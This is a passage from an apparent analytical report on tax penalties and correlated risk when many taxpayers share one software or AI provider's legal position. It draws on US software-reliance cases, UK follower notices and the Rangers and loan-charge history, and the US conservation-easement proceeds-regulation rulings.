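The best-known case in which a taxpayer avoided a penalty for an error made using tax software is the U.S. Tax Court's *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011). Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, had to report his wife's trust income from a form the couple had never received before. He bought a more advanced version of his tax software and entered the trust's name and number correctly, but a typing error left the interest income off the return. He then ran the program's checks, which did not reveal the omission. The court lifted a $1,859 penalty because the mistake was isolated and he had made a real effort to get the tax right.

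*Olsen* gives little help to users who share a provider's legal error. The mistake was the user's own and did not involve interpreting the law. The court also decided the case under a small-case procedure, so the ruling is not precedent. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr, 2013) argues that the court was wrong to grant even this much relief.

Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures* describes *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest*, a 2025 Tax Court case involving a claim that the software itself had failed. The company ran vehicle auctions and had to report cash payments above $10,000 to the IRS. After penalties for missed reports in 2014, it bought a program that was supposed to track the payments and print the forms. It filed 116 forms for 2016, but the IRS found that it should have filed at least 266 more and charged it $118,140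 in penalties.

The court rejected the IRS's "blanket assertion" that relying on software could never be reasonable cause, as the law firm Gray Reed notes. If the auction house had used the program correctly, a malfunction could in principle count as an event beyond its control. But the auction house could not say what had gone wrong, and it had no evidence that its staff had entered the payments properly. It had also ignored a warning sign, since the program had produced far fewer forms than the 212 recorded for 2014.

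These penalties were for missing reports and have their own rules on reasonable cause. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* notes that the court distinguished them from accuracy-related penalties. It also reads a footnote in *Morales* as suggesting that reliance on tax software might be reasonable if the taxpayer could prove a programming or instructional error.

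A shared error could make that proof easier to get. One user can't inspect a company's code and may not remember what the program asked. If the company admits to all its customers that the program was wrong, each customer has the evidence that the taxpayers in *Morales* lacked, but must still show that they entered their own facts correctly. But the defence is a poor fit for a contested legal position, because the program did what its maker intended and the maker's reading of the law was rejected. These users would do better to argue, as Bunney did, that the law gave their position enough support.

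### Relying on an adviser or a chatbot

American law is more lenient toward taxpayers who rely on a qualified adviser. A taxpayer who gives an accountant the full facts and follows the accountant's advice may avoid a penalty even if the advice is wrong. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court distinguished this reliance from relying on an agent to file a return on time, which does not excuse a late return. How to interpret a deduction is a matter of advice, so a chatbot's user might hope for the same leniency.

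In *Dasent* (2018), the Tax Court said that software is not professional advice. *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* (Wood, 2026) reports that the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS office that helps taxpayers, similarly considers reliance on AI advice unlikely to be reasonable unless a tax professional has checked the advice. The page Wood links to is public guidance from 2024, not a court ruling.

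There is a fair argument for giving chatbot users more protection. The adviser rule exists largely because ordinary people cannot judge whether an expert has misread a statute, and they are no better at judging a chatbot. Many use one because they can't afford an accountant. But an accountant answers to a professional regulator and can lose the right to practise, whereas AI companies tend to disclaim the role of adviser. The Washington Examiner's *How Congress can build off Trump's AI framework this tax season* quotes xAI's legal chief saying its chatbot, Grok, "is not tax advice". If relying on any chatbot excused a penalty, people would also have a reason to pick whichever one let them claim the most.

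Mock and Shurtz, in *The TurboTax Defense*, argue that the courts missed a chance to explain when reliance on software is justified, and that the Treasury should issue detailed guidelines. Soled and Galler, in *Tax Advice and AI*, consider the same question for generative AI and ask how Congress, the Treasury, the IRS and the courts should respond. They note that the older options, paying a professional or doing one's own research, did not always protect people from penalties either.

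The IRS's June 2026 guidance covers only tax practitioners' use of AI. It applies Circular 230, the existing rulebook for practitioners, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* (2026). Practitioners remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their work. According to the legal blog Larry's Tax Law, when they give written advice, they should use AI only as a starting point and review the result thoroughly.

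Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* calls for federal standards before each state writes its own. Another Bloomberg Government article, *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans—Pt. 2*, relies on *Boyle* to argue that checking whether a citation exists is a clerical task, so nobody can excuse a false citation by saying an AI supplied it.

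It remains open whether a client keeps the adviser defence when the adviser took the position from an AI model, a question Gray Reed raises but does not answer. If the client keeps it, two people could file the same claim, drawn from the same model, and only the one who paid an accountant would escape the penalty.

### Whether the software company is a preparer

American law places duties and penalties on a "tax return preparer", broadly anyone who prepares returns for pay, but not people who provide only mechanical help, such as typing. In 1985, the IRS applied this definition to computerised tax services in Revenue Rulings 85-187, 85-188 and 85-189. Under these rulings, a company could be a preparer if its program went beyond mechanical help and made substantive decisions about the tax.

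An AI agent that decides whether an expense is deductible seems to fall on the substantive side of that line. A chatbot that explains a rule in general terms and does not help prepare the return is further from the substantive side.

Even if the company counted as a preparer, it would not necessarily have to pay when a tax position failed. The main preparer penalty applies to positions with weak legal support, so a reading with substantial authority would not normally trigger it. Susan Morse concludes in *Regulating Compliance Robots* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) that tax law generally would not hold software makers liable for bad or aggressive advice. She also expects little meaningful liability under private law, despite the audit protection that companies write into their contracts.

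### The 2026 filing products

In Intuit's new version of TurboTax, an AI system called TurboTax Intelligence runs on top of the older kind of software, a fixed rules engine. The engine, which Intuit calls "IRS-certified", calculates the tax. AI agents copy figures from the user's documents into the return, look for errors and search for further deductions and credits.

A contested legal position could enter through either the calculation engine or the AI agents. If the engine contained a doubtful rule, it would apply that rule identically to every user. The AI agents decide earlier whether a user's circumstances fit a deduction, and the engine then calculates correctly from whatever they decide, so a correct calculation doesn't show that the user was entitled to the deduction.

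Intuit reports that people who used the deduction-finding AI claimed $173 more in the credits and deductions it covers. That figure measures what people claimed, not what they saved. A credit reduces tax dollar for dollar, but a $173 deduction saves someone who pays tax at 22% only about $38. The figure also doesn't show that the additional claims were correct.

Intuit also offers free tax guidance through connectors in Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, so a person who asks both chatbots the same question to get a second opinion could get Intuit's reading twice. Later in the filing season, some users will be able to have a human expert review, sign and file a return they prepared with AI. The expert takes responsibility for its accuracy, which makes this much closer to ordinary professional preparation. But if thousands of Intuit's experts follow the same internal guidance, their review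 may not make users' tax positions any more varied.

### What the accuracy guarantee pays

Intuit's 100% Accuracy Guarantee covers penalties and interest caused by the company's errors, but not the tax itself. *TurboTax messed up my returns and now I owe $2,000* (Elliott, 2026) describes the case of Thomas Fried, who had moved from Connecticut to New York. A human expert at TurboTax overlooked that New York taxes his Connecticut pension, so Fried had to amend his return and pay $2,000. Intuit acknowledged the mistake and agreed to process his claim under the guarantee's terms.

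Suppose a calculation error in the software causes someone to underpay federal tax by $2,000. The IRS finds the error after two years and charges simple interest of 7% a year, or $280, plus a 20% penalty of $400. The company's guarantee covers the $680 in interest and penalty. The user still pays the $2,000, which they would have owed anyway, but if they have already spent the money, they must now find it all at once.

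In the example of the million users, each owes $500 in tax and, at the same rate, $70 in interest. If the position had enough legal support to avoid a penalty, the guarantee would cost the provider $70 million in interest, and the users would owe $500 million in tax. A penalty on every return would add $100 million to the provider's cost.

All this assumes that the guarantee applies. It plainly covers the program's arithmetic errors, but it is less clear whether it covers a reading of the law that had respectable support when the user filed. The user could argue that the return was inaccurate, since the court has now held that the deduction was never available. The company could answer that its program calculated correctly under a reasonable view of the law.

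### Cautious software and users who overpay

Tax software has so far tended to avoid contested positions. In *Do Tax Compliance Robots Follow the Law?*, Morse (2020) found that programs such as TurboTax and H&R Block Online appear to read the substantive law conservatively and to follow IRS guidance, even where that guidance may oversimplify the law. In her tests, the programs did not offer users alternative ways to report income from selling blood plasma. The companies generally face no direct liability for getting the law wrong, so Morse attributes their caution to the market, where they sell "peace of mind" that an audit would undermine.

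*When Robots Make Legal Mistakes* (Morse, 2020) adds that the government may challenge a program that claims a doubtful deduction, but has no reason to complain about one that leaves out a deduction the law allows. The user rarely notices the omission either. A company that wants to avoid disputes will therefore prefer to err by leaving deductions out. Morse expects this preference to be stronger where a system can't explain its decisions, because its maker would struggle to show that a challenged claim was reasonable. She treats this as one incentive among several, and the pursuit of profit can push a company the other way.

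AI products may be less cautious than the software she tested. Intuit now advertises the extra deductions its AI finds, and in the chatbot tests described earlier, some chatbots accepted a client's account too readily. A company that makes a general chatbot and disclaims tax advice also has less of a reputation for safe returns to protect.

A cautious reading can also cost all the users money at once. If the provider leaves out the $500 deduction, which has a 60% chance of being upheld in court, each user gives up an expected $300. If a court later allows the deduction in another taxpayer's case, the million users will have overpaid by $500 million in total, and each must claim a refund before the deadline.

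Few of them are likely to do so unprompted. Senator Ron Wyden's office warned Intuit, in a letter about the Oregon error, that many users would not learn on their own that they had overpaid. That error was a plain mistake in the program, and a state employee happened to notice it. If the software instead followed a cautious reading that matched the tax authority's own guidance, officials would see no error.

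Tax software could also keep disputed deductions out of court. A judge can't rule on a deduction until someone claims it, and very few people will if the dominant programs leave it out. Morse suggests that the law may therefore drift towards readings that nobody has a reason to challenge.

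## British follower notices and the Rangers ruling

When a court rejects a tax position, the tax authority still has to collect from everyone else who took it. Each of them can argue that their own case is different, so the authority may have to fight thousands of disputes over a point it has already won. In 2014 the British Parliament allowed HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the country's tax authority, to press these people to give in by sending them follower notices. In a follower notice, HMRC warns them that a ruling in someone else's case also defeats their claim and that they risk a penalty if they carry on.

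### How a follower notice works

Under Part 4 of the *Finance Act 2014*, HMRC may send a follower notice only if all of these conditions hold:

1. HMRC has an open enquiry into the person's return or claim, or the person has an appeal under way.
2. The person claims a tax advantage, such as a relief or a refund, that results from "tax arrangements". Arrangements fall within this term if it is reasonable to conclude that gaining a tax advantage was their main purpose or one of their main purposes.
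3. HMRC is of the opinion that there is a final ruling whose principles or reasoning would deny the advantage if applied to the person's arrangements.
4. HMRC has not already sent the person a notice about the same advantage, arrangements, ruling and tax period.

A ruling becomes final when no further appeal is possible or the loser does not pursue one. Even a decision of the First-tier Tribunal, where most tax appeals begin, can qualify, although it does not bind other tribunals. HMRC normally has 12 months to send the notice, starting from the ruling or from when it received the return or appeal, whichever is later.

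The person then has 90 days to amend the return or sign an agreement giving up the claim. They can also object in writing, for example because the ruling does not apply to their case. According to HMRC's guide *Follower notices and accelerated payments*, an officer who had no part in the original decision considers the objection. If HMRC confirms the notice, the person has at least another 30 days to comply.

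Someone who still refuses can take the tax dispute to the tribunal, but if they lose, they face a penalty as well as the tax. The penalty was originally 50% of the disputed tax advantage. In 2021 Parliament cut it to 30% and added a separate 20% penalty for people who act unreasonably in bringing or running their appeal. HMRC can reduce the main penalty for people who co-operate, but not below 10%.

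A follower notice also allows HMRC to send an accelerated payment notice, which demands the disputed tax before the tribunal decides the case. Someone disputing £10,000 of tax may therefore have to pay it at once and risk losing another £3,000, or £5,000 if the tribunal finds the appeal unreasonable.

The penalty raises the chance of winning a person needs for a dispute to be worth pursuing. Let *T* be the disputed tax, *w* the chance of winning and *r* the penalty rate. A person who gives way pays *T*. A person who fights pays nothing if they win and (1 + *r*)*T* if they lose, an average of (1 − *w*)(1 + *r*)*T*. Fighting is cheaper on average only if *w* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). With no penalty, any chance of winning would be enough. At the original rate of 50% the threshold was one in three, and at 30% it is about 23%.

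This leaves out interest and legal costs and assumes that every loser pays the full main penalty. Legal costs matter a great deal in small disputes. A person who spends £200 to contest £500 of tax needs about a 54% chance of winning to break even at the 30% penalty rate.

### The Rangers ruling

Rangers Football Club, in Glasgow, paid its players partly through a trust. According to the official summary of the UK Supreme Court's *RFC 2012 Plc (in liquidation) (formerly The Rangers Football Club Plc)* (2017), the club paid money into a main trust and asked the trustee to move it into a smaller trust for the player's family. The player could then borrow the money, and the club told new signings that the loan would be larger than their wages after tax. The loan and its interest would come out of the player's estate when he died, which would also reduce inheritance tax. The club and its sister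 companies paid in more than £56 million, spread over 108 of the smaller trusts, according to Tax Journal's *Practical issues outstanding following Rangers* (2017).

The argument was that the players had received loans, which are not taxable pay. Tribunals accepted versions of this argument for years. *Independent Loan Charge Review 2025* (McCann, 2025), written for the British government, describes how HMRC failed to establish that income tax was due in cases involving the companies Dextra, Sempra and Household Estates between 2002 and 2007. HMRC then lost to Rangers in the First-tier Tribunal in 2012 and the Upper Tribunal in 2014, although it won a case against Aberdeen Asset Management over a more complex share scheme.

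On appeal to Scotland's Court of Session, HMRC argued for the first time that the club's payments into the trust were wages that the players had agreed to redirect, as Simmons & Simmons' *HMRC succeed in Rangers’ employee benefit trust (EBT) appeal* recounts. The court agreed in 2015, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld its decision in July 2017. Money that an employee earns is generally taxable as pay even if the employee agrees to let it go to someone else. Lord Hodge, who gave the judgment, added that the tribunal in the Sempra case had got this point wrong.

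An adviser surveying the decisions in 2009 would have found several defeats for HMRC and no sign of the argument that eventually won. An AI agent trained on the same decisions would probably have drawn the same conclusion. The ruling is also still open to criticism. In *RFC 2012 Plc (in liquidation) (formerly The Rangers Football Club Plc)*, the tax scholar Blackwell (2017) thinks nobody would dispute the court's general principles but finds its application of them suspect.

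HMRC's *Disguised remuneration* (2017), a public notice about the ruling, claimed the principle applied to a wide range of schemes, whatever kind of third party received the money. It listed schemes that used pension trusts, schemes that left the money in the trust without lending it, and various loan schemes for contractors. HMRC urged users to withdraw and settle, and said it would consider follower notices and accelerated payment notices in appropriate cases. For returns and appeals it already held, it had until July 2018 to send them. It is unclear how many notices it based on the Rangers ruling.

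### The loan charge

Follower notices could apply the Rangers ruling only to people with an open enquiry or appeal. The government had already announced a much broader measure, the loan charge, in 2016, and Parliament enacted it in 2017. The charge added up all the scheme loans a person had taken since 1999 and still owed on 5 April 2019, and taxed the total as income of a single year. It applied even where the time limit for an ordinary reassessment had passed.

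Adding the loans together could also raise the tax rate. Suppose a contractor borrowed £10,000 a year for eight years and would have paid 20% on each loan, or £16,000 in total. If the charge pushes half of the £80,000 into the 40% band, the tax rises to £24,000.

Many of the people affected were individual contractors rather than footballers. From about 2005, according to McCann, promoters took trusts that companies had used to pay bonuses and adapted them to pay contractors' regular wages. Many offered take-home pay of more than 80% of the contract's value. They marketed the schemes as compliant, cited barristers' opinions and often implied that HMRC approved. Users eventually included relatively low-paid workers in the National Health Service. The promoters thus gave thousands of people the same legal position without making clear how doubtful it was, and an AI provider's model might do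 the same to its users.

McCann, a former tax inspector, reports HMRC's estimate that the charge covers about 45,000 individuals. About 32,000 of them still had unresolved cases in 2025 and owed roughly £1.7 billion, including interest. HMRC has also referred to about 37,000 customers with outstanding liabilities, which may include employers. The median person with an outstanding liability owed £21,000 and had a current income of £50,000, while the 5% with the largest debts owed 38% of the total.

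McCann reports that ten people had taken their own lives, wholly or partly because of the anxiety and stress the charge caused, and HMRC told him of a possible eleventh as he finished his review. Other people described broken relationships, ill health and trouble at work. About a quarter of the people in HMRC's estimate will be 65 or older within five years, which will make it harder for them to pay.

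McCann insists the tax was due, but he considers the charge unfair and blames several parties. He thinks promoters probably mis-sold many schemes, certainly after 2010. HMRC opened thousands of enquiries but left them unresolved for years while it waited for the Rangers decision, and the delay allowed promoters to claim the schemes were uncontroversial. Larger companies could settle on generous terms between 2011 and 2015, but the individuals who came later got no comparable offer.

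The government has softened the charge twice. After a 2019 review by Lord Morse, a former head of public audit, it stopped applying the charge to loans made before late 2010. In November 2025, HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) accepted all but one of McCann's recommendations. Under the new settlement, HMRC works out the tax for each year in which the person received the loans, and drops late-payment interest and penalties. It also makes an allowance for promoters' fees and writes off a further £5,000 per person, with the total reduction capped at £70,000. The Treasury expected most people's liabilities to fall by at least half and about 30% of people to owe nothing.

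The government put the settlement into the Finance Bill for 2025–26. HMRC planned to start explaining individual terms to people in spring 2026 and to contact everyone in scope by the end of the 2027–28 tax year, according to Ross Martin's *Independent loan charge government response*. The offer is limited to people and employers who have not already settled and paid, according to HMRC's *Loan charge review* (2025). LITRG (2026), a group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, asked for the offer to cover those who had settled earlier. Without that change, someone who settled promptly could pay more than someone who held out, whereas follower notices are meant to encourage people to settle promptly.

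### How closely a ruling must fit

A person who receives a follower notice may have used the same scheme as the loser of the earlier case, or only a similar one. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Haworth) v Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue* (2021) is the leading decision on how closely the two schemes must match.

Mr Haworth had set up a trust that sold shares at a large profit in the 2000–01 tax year. Before the sale, trustees in Mauritius, which did not tax the gain, replaced the trustees in Jersey. British trustees took over after the sale but before the tax year ended. He argued that under the tax treaty between Britain and Mauritius, only Mauritius could tax the profit.

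The Court of Appeal had rejected a very similar plan in an earlier case, *Smallwood*. The outcome depended on where the trust had its "place of effective management", judged on all the facts. Two of the three judges held that the tribunal had been entitled to find that this was in Britain. HMRC drew seven "pointers" from one paragraph of the judgment, such as whether someone in Britain had devised the scheme and whether the trust was to leave the country only briefly. A panel of senior officials used the list to compare other taxpayers' cases with *Smallwood*. In May 2016 the panel approved a batch of 11 notices, including Haworth's, and the next month HMRC also demanded an accelerated payment of £8,786,288.40 from him.

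The legal dispute was about the word "would". The Act requires HMRC to hold the opinion that the earlier ruling would deny the advantage, but HMRC's lawyers had advised only that a tribunal was likely to reach the same result if all seven pointers were present. HMRC argued that this was enough.

Lady Rose held, and the other four judges agreed, that HMRC must believe there is "no scope for a reasonable person to disagree" that the ruling defeats the claim. Her main reason was that the penalty discourages people from going to court. When Parliament restricts access to the courts, judges read the restriction as going no further than its purpose reasonably requires. The court therefore upheld the decision to quash Haworth's notice, though his dispute over the tax continued separately.

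The judgment also describes what can make the match weaker:

- A small difference in the facts may matter, as it could in a dispute about where someone managed a trust.
- HMRC may have to reject the person's evidence as untrue before the earlier ruling fits.
- The person may have a legal argument that nobody raised in the earlier case. A taxpayer named Locke defeated a notice in this way, although he had used the same scheme as the people who lost.
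- The earlier ruling may be brief or unclear, or the taxpayer in that case may have had no lawyer.

Lady Rose thought HMRC could meet the test more easily when people had bought the same mass-marketed scheme. Users who all acted in the same way are therefore more vulnerable after an adverse ruling, because they cannot argue that their own case is different.

*Haworth* also exposed HMRC to a correlated loss. If HMRC had sent other notices on the view that "likely" was enough, the judgment put them all in doubt. Fieldfisher's *Up to £45 million of follower notice penalties* reports that HMRC had issued about 1,330 penalties since 2014, worth some £45 million, or about £34,000 each. The law firm suggested that all of them might be repayable, which was probably too sweeping, since a notice sent to someone with an identical scheme could well meet the stricter test. The count excludes everyone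 who gave way before a penalty arose, some of whom may have received a notice that HMRC should not have sent. Hayes and Jeffrey, in *The Supreme Court restricts the use of follower notices by HMRC*, reproduce what appears to be a statement from HMRC that it would contact the people affected. HMRC has since added Lady Rose's test to its guidance.

### The arguments over the regime

HMRC argues that thousands of similar claims are difficult to deal with individually, so it prefers to take a few representative cases to court and apply the result to the rest. It contends that before 2014 the other users had little reason to accept defeat. Some delayed paying the tax for months or years by pointing to small differences in their arrangements. An accelerated payment removes the benefit of delay because the government holds the money during the dispute.

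It is also arguably unfair for a person who pays on time to be worse off than one who keeps disputing a point the courts have settled. Every repeated case takes tribunal time away from someone with a new question. Lady Rose accepted that the purpose of the law was to deter such litigation.

HMRC's guidance applies this to an example scheme that produces artificial losses. A tribunal finds that one user was not carrying on a genuine trade. HMRC expects that another 25 people, who carried out identical transactions in different amounts, could all receive notices. A further 30, whose scheme differed only in the asset traded, very likely could too. For 20 more, whose scheme had different financing and involved greater risk, HMRC calls the decision much more finely balanced.

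Critics are most concerned about access to a tribunal, because nobody can appeal against the notice itself. A person can object to HMRC, seek judicial review as Haworth did, or wait for a penalty and appeal against that. By then they have already taken the risk that the penalty was meant to deter. Blackwell's *Unreasonably Limiting Recourse to the Courts?* also notes that HMRC can demand the tax before the court has decided. The pressure is the same however strong a person's arguments are, and people with the least money are least able to resist it.

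The regime also makes each follower depend on how well a stranger argued an earlier case. HMRC, for example, won the Rangers case with an argument it had not used in the first two rounds. A taxpayer might similarly lose a case that a better argument could have won, and the followers would then have to explain why the result should not apply to them.

*Haworth* addresses much of this criticism where the facts or arguments differ from those in the earlier ruling. For people with identical claims and no new arguments, HMRC has the better case, because another hearing would be unlikely to change the result. The stricter test does not help someone who has a good reason to resist but cannot afford to pay the disputed tax first.

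### Users of AI agents

Suppose the million users in the earlier example lived in Britain and each saved £500 through a doubtful deduction. If a court rejected the deduction on a pure point of law, the ruling would probably fit nearly all of their cases closely enough to satisfy *Haworth*. If the result instead depended on how each user had used a computer or a spare room, HMRC would have to look at the facts of each case.

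But HMRC probably couldn't send most of these users a follower notice, because the regime covers only arrangements with a tax-avoidance purpose. If someone buys a computer for work and lets an agent deduct the cost, it is hard to describe the purchase as an arrangement made to gain a tax advantage, even if the deduction is wrong. HMRC could still reassess the return under its ordinary powers.

The answer could change if the agent planned the transaction as well as reporting it. An agent might advise a contractor to receive part of their pay through a trust or a series of companies that serves no other purpose. The statutory test depends on what it is reasonable to conclude about the purpose of the arrangements in all the circumstances, so a user who followed the agent's instructions without understanding them might still fall within the regime. Many contractors similarly joined loan schemes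 they believed were compliant.

The notices would also be limited because HMRC can send one only if it has opened an enquiry into the user's return or the user is already appealing. Opening enquiries into a million claims of £500 each would be a lot of work. The loan charge shows that Parliament can remove such a limit for a particular group, but it did so by passing a new tax, and the results do not encourage repeating the approach.

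Users who did receive notices would have 90 days to decide whether to concede, and many would presumably ask the agent that had prepared their returns. If it gave them all the same advice, their decisions about conceding would be as closely linked as their original tax positions. The provider would also have an interest in defending its original reading. McCann saw a similar conflict among scheme promoters and recommended banning them from giving their customers further tax advice or preparing their returns. HM Treasury accepted the recommendation, but it is aimed at promoters and would not obviously cover the provider of a general AI agent.

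## A shared clause in American conservation deeds

After the U.S. Tax Court rejected a clause in other people's deeds, American landowners with the same clause came under pressure much like that created by a follower notice. Those who gave up at that stage conceded a point that some donors later won.

The clause appeared in deeds for conservation easements, which permanently limit what owners may do with their land, for example by ruling out houses or mines. The landowner gives the easement to a conservation charity, which can enforce the limit against every later owner. The landowner keeps the land and can usually deduct the easement's value from taxable income.

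American tax law normally allows no deduction for donating only part of one's interest in a property. Congress made a permanent exception for conservation easements in 1980, on condition that the gift protects its conservation purpose "in perpetuity".

### How to split the money if the easement ends

No deed can guarantee that an easement will last forever. The government may take the land for a road, or development around a protected meadow may leave it useless to wildlife. A court can then end the easement, and someone has to decide who gets the money when the land is sold.

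In 1986 the Treasury issued a rule for this situation, which the courts call the proceeds regulation. The deed must promise the charity a share of the proceeds from any later sale, and the charity must spend the money on similar conservation. The share must be at least the easement's fraction of the land's value on the day of the gift. If the deed omits this promise, the donor loses the entire deduction, even though the easement may never end.

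The dispute is about buildings the owner adds later. The New York Landmarks Conservancy, a charity that accepts easements, raised the problem while the rule was a proposal. Judge Guy repeated its example in a separate opinion in *Oakbrook Land Holdings LLC et al. v. Commissioner* (Moore, 2022). An owner has land worth $100,000 and gives an easement worth 10% of that. The owner then spends $2 million on rental housing, and the government later takes the whole property for $2.1 million. The IRS would give the charity 10% of the full price, but some deeds subtracted the value of the improvements first.

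| Method | Charity receives | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's reading: 10% of the full price | $210,000 | $1,890,000 |
| Disputed clause: 10% of the price less improvements | $10,000 | $2,090,000 |

The Conservancy called the larger sum a windfall for the charity. The complaint has some weight because the Conservancy was arguing against its own financial interest. The case for the IRS's method is that a charity needs money to protect land elsewhere after losing an easement.

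### Rulings for and against the clause

The IRS won the early cases. In *Coal Property Holdings* (2019), the Tax Court held that a defective deed could not be fixed by a saving clause, which is wording meant to bring a document into line with the law if its main terms break it.

In May 2020 the full Tax Court upheld the proceeds regulation in the case of Oakbrook Land Holdings, a Tennessee company. Oakbrook's deed promised the charity a fixed sum, minus the value of any improvements, instead of a percentage. Under that formula, the charity in the Conservancy's example would have received nothing.

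A month later the court applied its Oakbrook ruling to David and Tammy Hewitt of Alabama. David Hewitt had given an easement over 257 acres, most of which came to him through his family, and the couple valued the gift at $2,788,000. Their deed gave the charity a percentage of the land's later value, "minus any increase in value after the date of this grant attributable to improvements". The IRS demanded about $685,000 in tax for two years and another $271,000 in penalties. The Tax Court disallowed the deductions but removed the penalties.

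The Hewitts appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and won on 29 December 2021. In *Hewitt v. Commissioner*, Judge Lagoa (2021) held that the IRS's reading of the regulation was invalid because the Treasury had not followed the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal rule-making, which requires an agency to respond to significant public comments. The Treasury had received more than 700 pages of comments and said it had considered them all, but it never answered the Conservancy's point about improvements. Judge Lagoa did not find that the Hewitts' clause satisfied the regulation.

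Earlier in 2021, in TOT Property Holdings, the same court had sided with the IRS over almost identical wording. TOT had conceded that the regulation was valid, so the court decided only what it meant. The similarity between the two deeds suggests that their drafters worked from a common form, although Lagoa does not trace the wording's origin. People who share a text can therefore get different results even from the same court if only some of them raise the winning argument. That argument concerned the Treasury's conduct in the 1980s, so a lawyer or an AI agent comparing the clause with the regulation would have had little reason to think of it.

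On 14 March 2022 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, upheld the regulation in Oakbrook's appeal. Judge Moore wrote for the majority that the Conservancy had called the regulation unfair and said it would discourage donors, but had not addressed how to protect an easement's purpose forever, which was the problem the Treasury had to solve. In her view, the Treasury therefore did not have to respond to the Conservancy's comments.

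She contrasted the Conservancy's comment with one from a seller of smoked whitefish, who had warned food regulators that their cooking rule would destroy his product. Judge Guy thought the comparison helped the donors, because the Conservancy had warned that the rule would undermine the incentive Congress had created. But he would still have refused Oakbrook's deduction because he thought its deed violated the statute.

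The two appeals courts disagreed about what Congress wanted. A warning that the rule would deter donors was plainly significant if Congress wanted more easements, but the Treasury could more easily pass over it if Congress wanted only easements whose purpose would survive. Tax Controversy 360's *Sixth Circuit Denies Proceeds Regulation Rehearing Request, Sets Up a Circuit Split* (2022) reports that the full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in July 2022. The Supreme Court later declined to take it.

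Oakbrook's land was near Chattanooga, close to the Georgia border. A donor with the Hewitts' clause would have lost the deduction on the Tennessee side but could have kept it on the Georgia side. The law firm Miller & Chevalier expected donors in the Eleventh Circuit to keep their deductions if their deeds had no other fault, although the IRS could still challenge the claimed value. If one AI provider's agent had written the deeds, its users' losses would have been closely linked within each region but less so across the country.

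### The Tax Court changes its position

The Tax Court hears cases from the whole country, but it follows the rulings of the appeals court that would hear any appeal. In 2024 it decided a case from Oklahoma, where the appeals court had not ruled on the regulation. The Tax Court could therefore reconsider its own view, and on 28 March it abandoned its Oakbrook ruling.

In *Valley Park Ranch, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2024), Judge Jones adopted the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning. She noted that four of the six appeals judges who had considered the regulation, including Guy, thought the Treasury had made it improperly. Seven of the 13 Tax Court judges supported her opinion, two agreed only with the result, and four dissented.

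Valley Park's clause, unlike the Hewitts', left the charity's share to the court that ended the easement, unless state or federal law provided otherwise. Jones thought the clause would not have met the regulation's requirements if the regulation had been valid. The two judges who agreed only with the result thought that "Federal law" included federal tax law, so they saw no need to strike down the regulation.

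The Hewitts, Oakbrook and Valley Park had three different clauses, but all three disputes involved the same regulation. Similarly, an AI agent that writes a new clause for each user might not spread the risk if every version leaves out the promise the regulation requires.

Chief Judge Kerrigan dissented, arguing that reversing a four-year-old precedent without any compelling new argument would make the law less stable. Jones replied that the conflict between the appeals courts had already made it unstable. In a summary on the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2024), two professors called the change a "flip-flop" that would not help a court with more than 750 easement cases waiting.

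Donors in Tennessee gained nothing from the change, because the Tax Court still had to follow the Sixth Circuit in their cases. The change also did not reopen cases that had already ended. By Kerrigan's count, the Tax Court had refused deductions under the proceeds regulation in 21 cases between 2016 and 2021. An adverse ruling may be reversed, but the reversal mostly helps people whose cases are still open. If a provider advises all its users to concede after the first defeat, they may therefore lose the chance to benefit from a later victory.

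### Ordinary donors and inflated valuations

A family that had used a standard form could run into trouble over the disputed wording as easily as a promoter selling tax deductions. In a typical promoted scheme, investors buy shares in a partnership that owns land. An appraiser values the easement at far more than the purchase price of the land, and the investors divide a deduction worth several times what they paid.

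Congress has since restricted these schemes. Accounting Today's *IRS loses on conservation easements for now* describes a rule that bars the deduction if a gift by a partnership or some small corporations exceeds two and a half times the members' tax basis, which is roughly what they have invested. An investor with a basis of $100,000 gets no deduction if their share of the gift is more than $250,000. The rule applies to gifts after 29 December 2022, according to PKF O'Connor Davies' *Tax Court Invalidates Conservation Easement Regulation* (2024).

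Some of the valuations in the leading cases were also high compared with what the land had cost. Oakbrook bought 143 acres for $1.7 million in 2007. The next year it claimed $9,545,000 for an easement over 106 of them, after one of its founders had balked at the appraiser's first figure of $19.5 million. Valley Park claimed $14.8 million for an easement over 46 acres it had acquired in 1998, about 160 times the land's tax basis of $91,610. These figures are open to question, but neither the Sixth Circuit in *Oakbrook* nor the Tax Court in *Valley Park* decided what the easement was worth. The value of the Hewitts' easement was also still undecided after they won their appeal.

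The IRS could win more quickly by challenging a defective clause than by going to trial over land values. Judge Buch, one of the two judges who agreed only with the result in *Valley Park*, observed that the IRS often tried to dispose of easement cases without a trial. A defective clause also had a harsher effect than a corrected valuation.

Suppose a family claims $1 million for an easement worth $900,000, while a promoter's partnership claims $10 million for one worth $500,000. If a court corrects the valuations, the family can still deduct $900,000 and the partnership $500,000, but if it rejects the clause, neither can deduct anything. The family then loses a $900,000 deduction because of a drafting fault, although it overstated the value only slightly. Bloomberg Tax's *Conservation Tax Break Fight Shifts Now to Property Valuations* (2024) predicted that the *Valley Park* ruling would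 move the dispute to property values, where the size of each donor's overstatement would at least matter.

The number of court cases does not show how many deeds contained the clause. Buch reported that the Tax Court had over 425 easement cases in 2022 and more than 750 a year later, but these included disputes over valuation and other faults. In their appeal brief, published by Tax Notes as *Couple Denied Easement Deduction Argues Proceeds Reg Is Invalid*, the Hewitts claimed that the Tax Court's reading would affect "thousands of easement donations", but this was a litigant's claim rather than a count.

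### A 90-day window to repair the deeds

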